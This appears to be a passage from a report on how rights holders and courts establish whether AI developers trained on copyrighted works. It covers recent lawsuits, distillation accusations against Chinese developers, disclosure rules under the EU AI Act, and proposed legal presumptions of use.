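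The newspaper's examples could not show how often ordinary customers receive copied articles, so the plaintiffs asked for ChatGPT conversations. In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026 over OpenAI's privacy objections. If that sample were random and contained no copied articles, we could be 95% confident that copied articles appear in fewer than about one in 7 million conversations.

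By November 2, 2026, the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the case needed a trial. According to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 10.8 million works are at stake across all the publishers. The US government supports the developers' fair use defence (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*), and the news organisations have asked the judge to reject it.

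Perplexity has made an argument like OpenAI's in separate suits by The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune. It blamed copied answers on "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour by whoever typed the questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). Rights holders can weaken this defence by using short, ordinary prompts and recording all of them, including the ones that failed.

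#### GEMA and OpenAI

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, used simple prompts to ask ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine well-known German songs and received recognisable versions of them. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that the user is responsible for what a prompt produces.

The regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA on the main points of its case against OpenAI in November 2025. The judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the models' answers and found that the models had memorised them. They considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They held that memorising a text in a model's weights is a form of copying, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

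This is close to the argument from long matches in extraction research, but without a number. The judges did not need one because nobody disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data. If a developer denied this, the popularity of the songs would matter more, since lyrics of famous songs appear on hundreds of websites.

#### Cases decided on documents

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used for training. Ertan and colleagues point out that the June 2025 ruling relied entirely on documents and admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. Anthropic had bought and scanned some books and downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Contreras (2026) summarises the result as fair use for training but not for building a general library from pirated books. The parties settled for about $1.5 billion. The part of the case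 that led to the payment concerned how Anthropic obtained the books, which download records were enough to establish and a test of its model could not have shown.

Output tests did come up in *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later in the same court, but not to prove that Meta had trained on the authors' books, which it did not deny. The judge noted that even prompts designed to extract the books had not made Meta's Llama models produce more than about 50 words of any one book, which weakened the argument that Llama could replace the originals. Meta won on fair use, although the judge said such training would usually be unlawful. Contreras attributes the result to poor lawyering and lists a trial on other issues as still to come.

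*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is the closest a court has come to judging laundered data. Ross, a legal search company, trained its system on questions that a contractor's lawyers had written using Thomson Reuters's summaries of court rulings. In February 2025 the judge compared the summaries, the questions and the original rulings, found that 2,243 summaries had been copied, and ruled that Ross's use was not fair use. Contreras lists an appeal argued in June 2026. The proof came from the rewritten training text, which nobody outside the companies could have seen without the lawsuit.

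Getty Images sued Stability AI in London after Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, produced pictures with distorted Getty watermarks. The watermarks helped Getty win a narrow trademark ruling in November 2025. But Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom, which tests of a model's outputs cannot reveal.

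### Accusations of distillation

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions.

Anthropic gave more detail that month, accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies.

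This evidence consists of account logs. Neither company published a watermark test or any other statistic computed from the suspected student models. Logs can show who asked the questions, and a radioactivity test can show that the answers went into a model's training data, but neither can show both. An owner with logs and a test could compare the recorded answers with the student's behaviour, which was the most favourable setting in the distillation experiments.

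Public observations about DeepSeek's outputs were weaker evidence. In December 2024 users noticed that its V3 model sometimes answered that it was ChatGPT. In 2025 DeepSeek explained that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and said it had not deliberately distilled those models.

### Whether a court has weighed a p-value

No court in the rulings above weighed a p-value from a membership or watermark test, and no other court is known to have done so. One reason is that the developers in the leading training cases did not deny using the material. The dispute was over whether the use was lawful, so a test proving use would have added little.

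Ertan and colleagues expect this to change as developers learn to admit less. A p-value would then matter most against a developer that denies using the data and has no clear records. The judge would have to decide whether the error rate was reliable, with no earlier ruling as a guide.

### Evidence from inside the company

#### Inspecting the training data

US courts can make a developer open its files. In New York, OpenAI let the plaintiffs' experts search its training data under strict confidentiality rules, in some cases on computers without internet access. The scheme of Ertan and colleagues assumes that the judge never sees the training data. That assumption did not hold in New York, but it may hold in Germany, where courts have much narrower powers to order disclosure.

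Inspection almost entirely avoids the problem of error rates, since an article is either in the files or not. But it is expensive, and the defendant controls the machines being searched. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased search results on one of the machines, after experts had spent over 150 hours searching. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested. Experts also search for the text they know, so they can miss a laundered copy.

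An output test with an uncertain error rate may still help a plaintiff reach this stage, by giving them grounds to ask the judge to order an inspection that will settle the question.

#### Published summaries

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Under the Commission's template, developers must list the main public datasets and, for scraped data, the top 10% of web domains by volume. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

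A newspaper with a large archive might find its domain on the list, but a blogger almost certainly would not. A listed domain would show that the developer had collected something from the site, but the summary does not name individual works, so it cannot show that a particular article was used. An unlisted domain proves nothing. Rights holders consider the summary too vague. Developers object that more detail would reveal trade secrets, and listing every page in a web-scale collection would be a large task. California has required a less detailed public description of training datasets since January 2026.

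#### Presuming use

Some lawmakers want the developer to carry the burden of proof instead. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would create a presumption that an AI provider had used a protected work if an indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption. The Senate passed the bill in April 2026 and sent it to the National Assembly. In March 2026, the European Parliament called for a similar presumption in a resolution that does not bind the Commission.

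The TRAIN Act, a US Senate bill, is narrower. It would let a copyright owner subpoena a developer's training records if the owner believed in good faith that the developer had used its works. A court would presume copying only if the developer failed to comply.

Supporters argue that only the developer has the records and that a presumption of use would give it a reason to keep them. Opponents reply that a developer would have to disclose its whole training set to prove it had not used a work, and that to avoid the expense, small developers would pay for licences they did not need. Both arguments have force, and much depends on what counts as an indication of use. Suppose judges accepted a system's ability to summarise an article as an indication, and the system could summarise 90% of the articles it had used and 30% of those it had not, because other sites had reported the same story. If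 half of the disputed articles had been used, one presumption in four would be wrong. A planted string with a known error rate would be a much safer trigger.
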